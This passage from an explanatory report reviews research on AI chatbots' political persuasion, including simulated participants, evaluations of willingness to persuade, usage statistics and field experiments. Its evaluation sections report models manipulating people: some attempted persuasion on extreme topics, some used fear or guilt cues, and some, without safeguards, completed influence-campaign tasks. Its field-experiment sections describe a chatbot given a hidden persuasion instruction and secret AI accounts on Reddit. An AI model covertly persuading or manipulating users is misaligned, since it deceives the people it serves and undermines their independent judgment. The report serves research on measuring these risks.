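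Models did better when Shen and colleagues asked them to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the starting rating. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46, but the average error was 14 to 17 points on a 0–100 scale. Part of the correlation may come from the starting ratings alone, because a person who starts at 95 can fall much further than they can rise.

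### Ranking persuaders with the Bradley–Terry model

When judges compare persuaders two at a time, researchers can turn the results into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each persuader a positive number, called its strength. If A has strength a and B has strength b, the probability that a judge prefers A is:

P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

With strengths of 3 and 1, judges should prefer A in 3 / (3 + 1) = 75 percent of comparisons. Suppose they also prefer B to a third persuader, C, two thirds of the time. C then has a strength of 0.5, and the model predicts that A will beat C in about 86 percent of comparisons, even if nobody has compared them:

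3 / (3 + 0.5) ≈ 0.86

This prediction assumes that each persuader is equally strong against every opponent and on every subject. It would fail if A argued well about taxes but badly about immigration, and the judges had compared A and B only on taxes.

The ranking also doesn't measure how much beliefs change. Judges could prefer A 75 percent of the time whether A moves opinion by 10 points and B by 9, or A moves it by 0.2 points and B by 0.1. They could even prefer A's arguments without changing their opinion.

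Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) used the method in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* to rank 13 students and nine AI systems that debated British politics. Human judges made 9,702 comparisons between excerpts. Every AI system ranked above every student.

The researchers also ranked the debaters by who had won under formal rules, in which a speaker lost by conceding or withdrawing their opening claim. A student came first, and students took five of the top ten places. This suggests that sounding persuasive and winning an argument are different skills. But each AI system decided whether to concede, so one that rarely did could rank higher than its arguments deserved.

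### How well simulated participants match real ones

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared each simulated participant with the real person it was based on. They asked 391 people in Britain for their opinions on three topics, including universal basic income, showed them three Reddit comments on each, and asked again. Six models then simulated each participant, using the same comments and a profile of the person's background and personality.

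When the models were also given each person's real starting opinion, five of the six got the average final opinion about right. Their predictions for individuals were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale, depending on the model. The accurate averages are modest evidence, because many people did not change their opinion, so repeating the starting opinion might also have worked fairly well. When the models had to estimate the starting opinions from the profiles, all six failed, putting too few people at the extremes.

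The simulated people also changed their opinions more often than real people did, but by smaller amounts. The average shift can hide this difference.

The most worrying result for tests of persuasion is that the models' rankings of which comments were convincing had almost no correlation with those of the people they simulated. Real participants also disagreed widely about the comments, which limits how well any simulation could do. Still, a simulation that can't predict which comments convince people is a poor basis for deciding which chatbot is more persuasive.

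Simulations can also overstate effects. Pohl and colleagues describe earlier work in which models reproduced the main results of psychology and management experiments, but with larger effects than in people. The error therefore depends on the task, and researchers can't correct for it with a single adjustment.

The evidence on subgroups is mixed. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) describes earlier research in which models reproduced the survey answers of different social groups when given matching backgrounds. But in Pohl and colleagues' study, giving models background profiles did not consistently improve accuracy. GPT-5.2's simulated participants responded differently according to ethnicity and education, although neither had a clear effect among the real participants.

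A test that uses simulated people could miss real differences between countries. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments with human participants, results in India differed from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

### When repetition beats argument

The choice of simulated participant can change which chatbot looks most persuasive. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading models with a deliberately bad persuader that only repeated that a claim was true, or that it was false. The bad persuader ranked second out of six when an ordinary language model played the listener, and first when the listener also had a description of how beliefs on the subject were linked.

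In one conversation, repeating a sentence moved the simulated listener's belief by 89 points out of 100, while GPT-5's arguments moved it by less than one. Moore and colleagues did not test the repeated sentence on people, but it seems unlikely to persuade them better than real arguments. A developer who used such a listener to train a chatbot could end up rewarding repetition.

Moore and colleagues built an alternative that stores the listener's beliefs as a network of linked probabilities. A language model splits each message into separate arguments, a program adjusts the relevant beliefs, and a language model writes a reply that fits the new beliefs. The bad persuader ranked last when tested on this listener.

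A model judge rated the network's conversations 81 out of 100 for human likeness, about the same as real people's (80) and well above the ordinary simulated listener's (65), though this rating has the weakness of any model judge. Compared directly with real people's beliefs, the network's average error was 0.143 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the ordinary listener's was 0.145. The network fixes an obvious fault, but there is little evidence yet that it predicts people better than the ordinary listener does.

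### Simulated publics

To track opinion across a population, researchers run simulations in which artificial people exchange messages, update their opinions and write new messages over many rounds. The result depends on the rule for how people influence one another. For example, if half the population starts at 20 on a 0–100 scale and half at 80, and everyone hears from everyone else, three simple rules lead to three different outcomes.

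| Rule of influence | Where opinions end up |
|---|---|
| In each round, people move halfway from their current opinion to the average | Everyone approaches 50 |
| People always give equal weight to their original opinion and the average | 35 and 65 |
| People listen only to those within 30 points of their own opinion | 20 and 80 |

The second rule is a simple case of the Friedkin–Johnsen model, and the third is an example of bounded confidence. A researcher who chose the first rule would conclude that discussion ends polarisation, while one who chose the third would conclude that discussion has no effect on it.

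Simulations that use language models still depend on researchers' assumptions. They use the model's learned patterns of response instead of a written rule, and those patterns are harder to inspect. Researchers still choose who talks to whom and what everyone believes at the start. According to Pohl and colleagues, many researchers begin with random opinions and check only the overall outcome, sometimes against a mathematical model. Agreement with such a model shows only that two sets of assumptions lead to similar results.

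Errors can also build up from round to round, which Pohl and colleagues call simulation drift. Their simulated participants were accurate on average only when they started from real opinions, but after the first round of a population simulation, every starting opinion is itself simulated. Pohl and colleagues inferred this risk from single-round tests, so it is unclear how fast the errors would grow.

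### Willingness to persuade and success at it

A chatbot may try to persuade someone and fail, or refuse to try when it would have succeeded. Simulated conversations are better suited to measuring a chatbot's willingness to persuade than its success, because researchers can observe its behaviour directly.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) at the research organisation FAR.AI designed such a test in *It's the Thought that Counts*. They instruct a chatbot to persuade a user of one of 600 statements, which range from harmless opinions to support for terrorism. A second model plays the user, who disagrees, and a third decides whether the chatbot's message is an attempt to persuade. The third model's verdicts largely matched those of human annotators. The main results cover only the chatbot's first reply, so they depend little on whether the simulated user would then react realistically.

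In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), Kowal, Timm and colleagues report that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted persuasion in fewer than 10 percent of cases on clearly harmful topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in nearly all cases, up from 35 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro's rate fell to 75 percent when the researchers removed two sentences from the instructions, and to about 25 percent when they used its high-reasoning setting. Nobody can ethically test whether such attempts would work on real people.

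Google DeepMind has measured both a model's willingness to manipulate and its success, with real participants. In Akbulut and colleagues' conversations about public policy, 8.8 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's responses contained a manipulative cue, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, when researchers gave it only a hidden goal, and 30.3 percent did when researchers told it to manipulate. Both versions changed more people's beliefs than information cards did, but the two did not differ significantly. A model judge counted the cues, after the team had checked its accuracy against human annotations. Cues were more common in simulated conversations than in real ones, so simulated users can distort measurements of willingness too.

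Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro found that the model attempted manipulation more often than earlier models, but found no evidence that it was more successful. Kowal and colleagues object that the odds of a change in belief had roughly doubled on average since Gemini 2.5, and that the test had too few participants to show whether the increase was real. Google's result therefore doesn't rule out a substantial rise in persuasiveness.

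Anthropic tests whether Claude will help with influence operations, which are coordinated efforts to manipulate the public, for example through fake accounts. In simulated conversations that imitated the tactics of these operations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately 90 percent of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 94 percent.

Anthropic also tested for the first time whether models could plan and run a campaign by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task when safeguards were in place. Without safeguards, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview completed more than half of the tasks, though Anthropic says they would still need substantial human direction. Completing the tasks shows that a model can run parts of a campaign, but not that the campaign would change anyone's opinion.

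OpenAI has tested persuasion on both real and simulated people. Siasat's *Latest AI model poses 'medium risk' for political persuasion via text* describes OpenAI's 2024 test of GPT-4o's effect on participants' political opinions, which put text just inside the "medium" risk category and voice in "low". In two of OpenAI's later tests, one model tries to get another to donate money or say a particular word. A high score on these tests may reflect how easily the second model is persuaded more than how easily people are.

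### What safety frameworks require

OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it had removed persuasion from its main safety framework, which determines which dangerous capabilities it tracks. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company's argument that persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and that many of the risks needed society-wide solutions. Mowshowitz found this unconvincing. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) rates the models on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement.

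Yet manipulation is one of four risks in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The framework sets out levels of risk for the other three, but calls the approach to manipulation "exploratory". OpenAI argues that monitoring models after release may work better than testing them before. Monitoring can catch real influence operations that tests were not designed to detect, but only once they are under way, and it does not measure whether they change people's minds.

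Akbulut and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code, like the AI Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure attempts to manipulate, partly because a model's behaviour is visible before release. Simulated conversations can provide evidence of such attempts, but testing outcomes requires real people.

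## How often people discuss politics with chatbots

A chatbot can change political opinions only in conversations where politics comes up, and these can be rare. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40 percent of the people assigned to the persuasive chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned universal basic income.

Estimates of everyday use vary widely. In autumn 2026, about 8 percent of American adults said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections. Only about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and in 0.01 percent the user asked whom or what to vote for. These figures can all be right, because the first is a share of adults and the others are shares of conversations.

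### What people say in surveys

A survey can include people who never use chatbots, so it can estimate a share of the whole population. The 8 percent figure in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults on 12–18 October. About half of American adults use chatbots for some purpose.

A local news report, *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), also gives the share for smaller groups: 15 percent of chatbot users, 11 percent of adults under 50, and 4 percent of older adults. Of those who used chatbots for election information, 76 percent looked up candidates' positions, 71 percent checked claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40 percent wanted suggestions on how to choose a candidate. That last group is about 3 percent of all adults (0.40 × 0.08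 ≈ 0.03).

Pew recruits its panel at random, but the response rate was 3 percent after counting people who declined to join or later left. Weighting corrects for differences in age and other known characteristics, but it may miss an unusual interest in politics among people willing to answer surveys for years.

People may also forget a quick question they asked weeks ago, or not think of the AI summary above their search results as a chatbot. Some may be reluctant to admit using AI at all, and *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gives this bias as a reason to study real conversations as well.

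### Records of conversations and browsing

Public collections of chats show what people typed, but they don't include everyone's chats. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9 percent of 4.30 million conversations from 2023 to 2025. About three quarters of the conversations came from WildChat, which collected chats from people who agreed to their release in exchange for access to ChatGPT. The rest came from a site for comparing models and from conversations that users had chosen to share.

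People who know that strangers may read their questions may withhold some, and people who share a chat may choose an entertaining one. The share of political content varied several-fold across platforms and regions, so the 3.9 percent figure partly reflects the mix of collections. Zu warns against treating it as an estimate for all users.

Donated histories avoid part of this problem because people wrote most of the messages before they knew about the study. Karnam and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under European data protection law and hand them over. They collected 138,000 conversations, most often about health and finance. But participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, which excluded casual users. Sixty-one percent were men, and only four were 65 or older. People with very private chats may also have declined to take part.

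Browser tracking shows what else people do online, but often not what they ask a chatbot. *Exposed* (2025) used a panel of about 1,200 Americans who had installed tracking software in return for rewards. The software recorded the websites they visited but removed the identifying parts of the addresses, so the data can show that someone opened ChatGPT but not whether they asked about politics.

*The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses data on all of a household's browsing on one computer, including what people did before and after visiting a chatbot. These data could help show whether chatbots replace news sites, but they miss conversations on other devices. *GESIS Surf* (2026) describes a newer browser extension that saves pages as the user saw them. It could also capture the chatbot's answers, but only in the browser where it is installed and only for people willing to be watched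 so closely.

### How the definition changes the share

AI companies can analyse far more conversations than researchers can collect. Anthropic has Claude read a sample and answer fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, then publishes totals. Its *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives results from 250,000 conversations in one week, and its *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) adds figures for Election Day. The table also includes an earlier figure from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis by Free Systems, a newsletter about AI and democracy.

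| What counts as political | Period, 2026 | Share of US conversations |
|---|---|---|
| "Politics and public record" as the main topic | April–May | About 0.5% |
| Asking whom or what to vote for | One week before the midterms | About 0.01% |
| Elections or voting | The same week | 0.51% |
| Politics, public policy or social issues | The same week | 5.75% |
| Elections or voting | Election Day | More than 5% |
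| Politics, broadly defined | Election Day | About 10% |

Within the same week, the broadest definition gives a share more than 500 times as large as the narrowest. The two figures of about 0.5 percent are similar only by coincidence. The spring figure covers conversations mainly about politics or public records, while the autumn figure covers elections and voting, regardless of what else the user was doing with politics.

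The measured share of political conversations also depends on how long conversations are classified. Zu counted a conversation as political if any of the user's messages were, so a long chat about gardening with one question about a tax law would count. The spring figure would leave that chat out because it is based on each conversation's main topic. Zu's definition also includes practical tasks such as drafting a complaint to a government agency.

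No definition of a political conversation will satisfy everyone. When two people classified 1,140 visits to news sites for *Beyond the Link* (2025), they disagreed most about items on the economy, health and education. A question to a chatbot about the price of health insurance is hard to classify for the same reason.

Between the October report and Election Day, the broad share rose by about four points, and the share for elections and voting rose by at least four and a half. Nearly all the growth came from questions about the election, while other political conversations stayed at about 5 percent. A study that sampled only a quiet week would miss this tenfold rise in election questions.

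The 0.01 percent figure is the least certain. It represents at most 25 conversations in the sample, so chance alone could easily have produced 15 or 35. If Claude wrongly flagged just one conversation in 10,000, mistakes could account for the whole figure. The spring data offer a rough check, as 3 percent of the political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation:

0.5% × 3% = 0.015%

The similar result makes it more plausible that such conversations are rare, but it is based on what Claude produced, not what people asked for. A person might ask for a recommendation and get a comparison of candidates instead. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), ChatGPT tells a West Virginia voter that it shouldn't say how to vote, then spends hours helping him compare the candidates with his values.

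A chatbot can influence a voter through its choice of facts, even if it doesn't recommend anyone. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding how to vote in judicial races and on ballot measures than in prominent contests. Voters know less about these races and measures, and the Massachusetts experiment on psychedelic drugs suggests that a chatbot may have more influence there. Even a small overall share of conversations could therefore include many of those most likely to affect a vote.

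All these company figures are for Claude, whose users are not typical. Computing and mathematical work makes up roughly 30 percent of its usage, according to Anthropic, but only 4 percent of American jobs. Comparable figures for its larger rivals are hard to find. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) lists questions people ask ChatGPT, such as how to register and where to vote, but does not give their frequency. Google has released data on the use of Gemini, but Free Systems found the categories too broad to separate politics from other topics.

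Comparisons over time are also difficult. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reported that election-related activity made up under 0.5 percent of all use, rising to just over 1 percent in the weeks before that year's US election. Those figures include use of software that businesses build on Claude, so comparing them with the 2026 figures for the consumer app may exaggerate the growth.

### A share of conversations is not a share of people

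Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 conversations with a chatbot in a month, roughly the average rate in the donated ChatGPT histories. If 150 of them ask about the election once, the share of conversations is:

150 / (1,000 × 20) = 0.75%

Suppose 1,000 people have 20,000 conversations with a chatbot, and 150 of them ask about an election once each. Then 15 percent of users have asked about the election, the same proportion as in Pew's survey, but only 0.75 percent of conversations are about it. If ten enthusiasts had 15 election conversations each instead, the share of conversations would still be 0.75 percent, but only 1 percent of users would have asked. A company's figure for the share of conversations can't distinguish these cases on its own.

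This explains most of the apparent conflict between Pew's survey and Anthropic's data on election questions. It goes only part of the way on voting advice. Pew's figures imply that 6 percent of chatbot users wanted suggestions on how to choose (0.40 × 0.15), or 60 people in the example. If each asked once during a six-month campaign, they would account for 0.05 percent of conversations:

60 / (1,000 × 20 × 6) = 0.05%

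That is still five times Anthropic's figure. The remaining gap may come from wording, since "suggestions about how to choose" covers more than asking whom to vote for. Claude's users may also differ from other people, or survey respondents may have misremembered what they asked.

Conversation counts also don't measure length. The West Virginia voter's hours-long discussion could count as one conversation, the same as a single question about when polls are open, although it gave ChatGPT far more opportunity to influence him.

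### What primary elections do to political conversations

Free Systems used the staggered dates of state primaries to estimate how much an election increases political use of Claude. Eleven states held congressional primaries in May 2026, and eight had enough political conversations for Anthropic to publish figures for both April and May. In those eight states, the average political share of Claude use rose from about 0.4 percent in April to 0.5 percent in May.

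Something else could have caused the rise, such as a national news story or an update to Claude. Free Systems therefore compared the eight states with 22 that held their primaries later, where the share barely changed. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the group of interest:

(0.5 − 0.4) − (about 0) ≈ 0.1 percentage points

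Compared with the later states, Free Systems estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 0.1 percentage points, or 20 percent, which is one extra political conversation in every thousand. If the share in the later states had also risen by 0.1 points, the estimate would have been zero. In percentage points, the end of the tax season had about twice as large an effect as a primary: conversations about tax fell from 0.34 percent in April to 0.14 percent in May.

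The method assumes that, without the primaries, the share would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states. Nobody can observe that directly, but checks on other topics can reveal some violations. For example, if students in the May states had stopped asking for homework help earlier than those in the other states, every other topic would have gained share there, including politics. Free Systems ran placebo checks on geopolitics, personal finance, news writing and news aggregation, where a primary should have little or no effect, and found no similar increases.

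Free Systems then repeated the calculation for all 210 topics with enough data. Only two rose more in the May states, relative to the later ones, than politics did. If primaries had no effect and every topic were equally likely to take any place in the ranking, politics would finish in the top three only about 1.4 percent of the time:

3 / 210 ≈ 0.014

This is fairly strong evidence that the rise was real, though eight states are too few to measure its size precisely. The true effect may be larger. Google searches for "primary election" were already higher in the May states in April, so some of the extra conversations with Claude had probably started by then, and the comparison would count them as part of the normal level.

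The data can't show whether more people asked about politics or the same people asked more often. They also can't show whether the conversations changed any votes.

Elections may change what people say about politics more than how often they discuss it. Zu compared American conversations just before and after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner in November 2024. Political conversations became only slightly more common, if at all, but users expressed more opinions, stronger emotions and more extreme positions. Conversations outside the United States showed no such change. The election was already dominating the news when the comparison began, so the finding doesn't contradict the surge on Election Day in 2026.

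### What outside researchers can see

Free Systems could do this analysis because Anthropic publishes totals by topic, month and state. In 2026 the company also let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, write questions for Claude to answer about a sample of conversations (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). Each group received results from about 250,000 conversations but never saw the conversations themselves, and business customers' data were excluded.

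Anthropic chose groups it already knew and paid for the analysis. It could review their write-ups for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that could help people misuse AI, but the groups were free to publish unflattering findings. Before handing over the results, Anthropic removed or redacted categories covering 3 to 4 percent of the conversations in each study, including descriptions of how users had evaded its safeguards.

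Anthropic warns that Claude, when analysing conversations, will find a problem in every one if the question doesn't allow "none" as an answer, and that its descriptions sometimes assume the worst. If researchers asked "How did the chatbot favour one political side?", Claude could therefore find bias in every conversation. Anthropic also drops any category with too few users, to protect their privacy, and plans to raise the minimum substantially. This is most likely to remove rare requests, such as those for voting recommendations. Each study uses a new random sample, so researchers can't follow the same users through a campaign.

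In Europe, the Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to give vetted researchers data for studying risks to society, including risks to elections. The duty applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the law has no separate category for chatbots. Data protection law also lets people request their own records, which they can then donate to researchers. This allows researchers to follow the same people for years and ask how they voted, but they have to recruit and pay every participant.

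## Field experiments on persuasion in everyday use

In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot's hidden arguments moved opinions roughly a tenth as far as one openly persuasive conversation did. Many participants never encountered the arguments, but even those who did hardly changed their minds.

### The cost of reaching and persuading a voter

As Chen and colleagues argue, a voter must receive a message before accepting it, so the effect on a population is:

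share who receive the message × average effect on those who receive it

Nearly everyone in a survey experiment is exposed to the persuasive message, but campaigns have to pay to reach people, so Chen and colleagues estimated the cost of each persuaded voter. They started from their survey experiment on immigration, in which a chatbot conversation and a three-minute video each raised support for a policy by about 13 percentage points. About 5 points remained after five weeks, and they used that figure for both methods.

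People pay less attention to an advertisement on YouTube than to a video that a researcher pays them to watch. Chen and colleagues therefore asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would survive on YouTube. The answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, with a median of 14 percent. They used the lowest answer, along with a price of $50 per 1,000 views, which campaign professionals gave for the 2024 election season. Each view then costs 5 cents and persuades 0.05 percent of viewers:

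$0.05 / 0.0005 = $100 per persuaded voter

The researchers tried three ways of finding people for the chatbots to talk to. The last column shows the cost per point, which is the cost of a conversation divided by the 5-point effect.

| Recruitment | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta, no payment | $3.68 | $74 |
| Advertisement on Meta, $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 |
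| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

Chatbots look cheaper mainly because Chen and colleagues cut the effect of advertising by 99 percent and didn't cut the chatbot's effect at all. With the experts' median answer of 14 percent, an advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter:

$0.05 / (0.05 × 0.14) ≈ $7

Even the cheapest chatbot method beats advertising only if advertisements keep less than about 2 percent of their effect outside the experiment. The chatbot figures also favour chatbots by counting any conversation in which the user wrote at least one message. In the paid Meta campaign, 73 of 102 people wrote a second message, and counting only those people would raise the cost from $53 to about $73. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may overstate the chatbot's effect, since people who came from Meta seemed less willing to engage than Prolific participants. Even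 with these assumptions in chatbots' favour, the estimated saving is modest.

It would also be hard to reach many people this way. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, fewer than 1 percent wrote two messages to the chatbot. Chen and colleagues calculated that showing it to 130 million Americans would yield about 57,000 votes, or roughly 440 per million viewers. Their heavily discounted YouTube advertisement would yield 500 per million. The 2026 journal version still finds that traditional methods are easier to scale up, according to Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*

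Better models reduce only part of the cost. In the later survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, newer chatbots had about 1.5 times the effect of an advertisement on immigration. If that advantage lasted for weeks, the $48 figure would fall to about $32, but the campaign would still have to find people willing to talk. Simon also thinks it is harder to get people's attention than to persuade them once they are listening.

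A company that runs a popular chatbot already has millions of users, and it could add a hidden instruction to persuade them at almost no cost. Velez and colleagues designed their experiment to imitate this.

### An assistant with a hidden instruction

The researchers built a chatbot platform with features such as web search and voice conversations. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For the first four weeks, they paid participants to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, so that participants would be familiar with it before any persuasion began. Participants could also import their preferences from their usual chatbot. Average trust in the new chatbot rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

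In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups:

- 1,422 people used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- 632 people also used the chatbot without the instruction, then had one openly persuasive conversation about universal basic income in the final survey.

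During the final survey, the first two groups had a conversation about autumn instead. People in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, but they chose what to talk about.

The instruction was deliberately mild. The chatbot could bring up basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only when the user was already discussing a related topic, such as jobs, taxes or poverty. If it added the argument in a closing paragraph that sounded forced, a second model removed that paragraph before the user saw it.

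Velez and colleagues chose basic income to give the chatbot a good chance of persuading people. Few Americans have firm opinions about it, politicians from both parties have supported similar ideas, and it fits naturally into conversations about money and work.

### How many people it reached and how far they moved

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the first group to encounter an argument about basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then put an economics story at the top of each user's daily news digest and, a week later, added suggested questions about economics to the home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair.

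By the end, basic income had come up in at least one conversation for 60 percent of the first group. The chatbot raised the subject in about 3.4 percent of the group's conversations. At the earlier pace, reaching 60 percent would have taken another 11 weeks.

A company would have even fewer chances to persuade users on most other political issues. On this platform, 4.5 percent of conversations were about everyday money and work and 1.8 percent about economic problems, but only 0.3 percent were about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion.

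The table compares the effects of the two kinds of persuasion, with 95 percent confidence intervals where the researchers report them.

| Measure | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations (SD) | 0.034 (0.000 to 0.069) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Percentage points of support for $1,500 a month | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

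The hidden effect is only just statistically significant in a test for movement in the intended direction. None of the seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected an effect. The 1-point change in support can't be distinguished from zero. It is based on one of the scale's three questions, and reducing the answers to support or no support discards information about smaller shifts.

The tenfold difference is also approximate. If the true hidden effect were at the top of its interval, the open conversation would have been about five times as effective.

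A real 1-point effect could still matter in a close election, but this experiment was too small to detect one reliably. The margin of error came from a standard error of 1.36 points. With the same 80 percent power as in the earlier sample-size example, the researchers would have needed about 37,000 people to answer the final survey, compared with the 2,566 who did:

2,566 × (2.8 × 1.36)² ≈ 37,000

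### Why rarity does not explain the whole gap

The 0.034 SD figure is an intention-to-treat effect, which averages over everyone assigned to the persuasive chatbot, including people who never saw an argument. It could therefore be small because few people saw one. To test this, Velez and colleagues estimated the complier effect, which is the effect on people who saw an argument because of their assignment.

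Assignment to the persuasive chatbot raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which it argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. This is lower than the 60 percent exposure figure mainly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without clearly taking that side. Dividing the average effect by this share gives:

0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.067

The researchers divided before rounding, so they report 0.068 SD, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.136. The method assumes that the instruction affected opinions only through these conversations. If some of the less clear mentions also persuaded people, 0.068 is too high.

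If rarity were the whole explanation, people who encountered an argument should have moved about as far as those who had the open conversation. The average effect across the group would then have been about 0.18 SD:

0.51 × 0.36 ≈ 0.18

The actual effect was less than a fifth of that. There was also no sign of a larger effect among people who were likely to encounter more arguments, judging by their conversations before the experiment. The third expected to encounter the most arguments had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third.

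The arguments were also short. In a typical conversation where the chatbot raised basic income, the sentences that named it came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. If persuasion rose in proportion to the number of words, 54 words would produce an effect of about 0.09 SD:

0.36 × 54 / 212 ≈ 0.09

That is within the interval for the complier effect, so brevity could account for much of the gap. But people who had any persuasive conversations had 2.7 on average, or roughly 150 words in total. If the effects of those words had accumulated over the eight weeks, the overall effect should have been larger. A brief aside also gives the chatbot little chance to respond to objections, and people may forget it before the next one.

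Fading probably matters, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while a hidden argument might have been weeks old by the final survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in which the subject could be raised in the 24 hours before that survey. Among them, the estimated complier effect was 0.14 SD, about two fifths of the open conversation's effect. This estimate is only suggestive, because the team chose the analysis after seeing the results and people who had recently discussed economics may differ from others.

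Nobody knows how much of the open conversation's effect lasted, because the team cancelled the follow-up planned for four weeks later. If the effect faded as fast as GPT-4o's did in the *Science* study, it would fall from 0.36 SD to about 0.14 SD after a month, and the gap between the two methods would be much smaller than tenfold.

Secrecy itself doesn't seem to have made the persuasion weak, since hidden persuasion had a larger effect when the researchers made sure that the subject came up and the chatbot could argue at length. In a pilot during the first four weeks, they paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, it gave a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 SD, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. By the final survey, about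 nine weeks after the pilot, the effect was no longer detectable.

### Whether users noticed

People who used the persuasive chatbot were slightly more likely to say it felt biased and was trying to persuade them. Both ratings were about 0.13 points higher than in the control group on a five-point scale. They were also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by similar amounts. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company risks losing users if it makes its chatbot persuasive, and that stronger persuasion would be easier to notice.

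The evidence that users would leave is weaker. During the eight weeks, people with the persuasive chatbot sent about as many messages as the others and trusted their chatbot just as much. But they were paid to keep using it, so dissatisfied participants had a reason to stay that ordinary customers wouldn't have.

The open conversation added 1.55 SD to the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, about 12 times as much as the hidden instruction did. Its effect on opinion was also about ten times that of the hidden instruction, so hiding the arguments reduced suspicion and persuasion by similar proportions.

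### How far the result applies

Hidden persuasion was probably easier in this experiment than it would be for a real company, because the researchers picked an issue on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to have more conversations, and changed the platform to encourage talk about economics. On abortion or a presidential candidate, the chatbot would probably have had fewer chances to persuade people and less effect when it tried.

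Other features of the study could have made the effect smaller. The instruction was restrained, and the researchers gave the models no special training in persuasion. A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, write longer arguments or steer web searches towards sources on one side. It could also do this for years, with users who trust the chatbot more than participants trusted one they had used for a month. For ethical reasons, the researchers had told participants that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

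The participants also weren't typical voters. Fewer than one in a thousand people who received an invitation enrolled. Just over half of the participants in the experiment were registered Democrats, compared with 39 percent of all registered voters in the three states, and 83 percent had voted in 2024, compared with 72 percent of registered voters there. Politically engaged people tend to be harder to persuade, so the effect on a less engaged public could be larger.

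The experiment's most important limit is that it tested only one issue. A company might try to shift users to the left or right on every issue at once, which would give the chatbot many more chances to persuade them. Velez and colleagues point out that such a slant would also appear in more of the chatbot's answers, so outside auditors who repeat the same questions over time would have a better chance of detecting it. The experiment is good evidence that occasional short asides have little effect on opinions about basic income, but it doesn't rule out a larger effect from a bolder or broader campaign.

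Tadepalli argues that if persuasive AI worked outside studies, there should be signs of it by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. The lack of visible cases is a reason to doubt very large effects, but it is weak evidence against small ones, because a shift of a percentage point or so would be almost impossible to detect in an election result.

### A secret test on Reddit

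University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, joining arguments that people had already started. This let them reach people without paying participants or running a chatbot service. According to Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the team reviewed AI-written comments and then posted them from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025.

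Forum users give a "delta" to comments that change their minds. The Decoder reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, or about 8 per 100 comments. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports the draft paper's main claim that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as those written by people.

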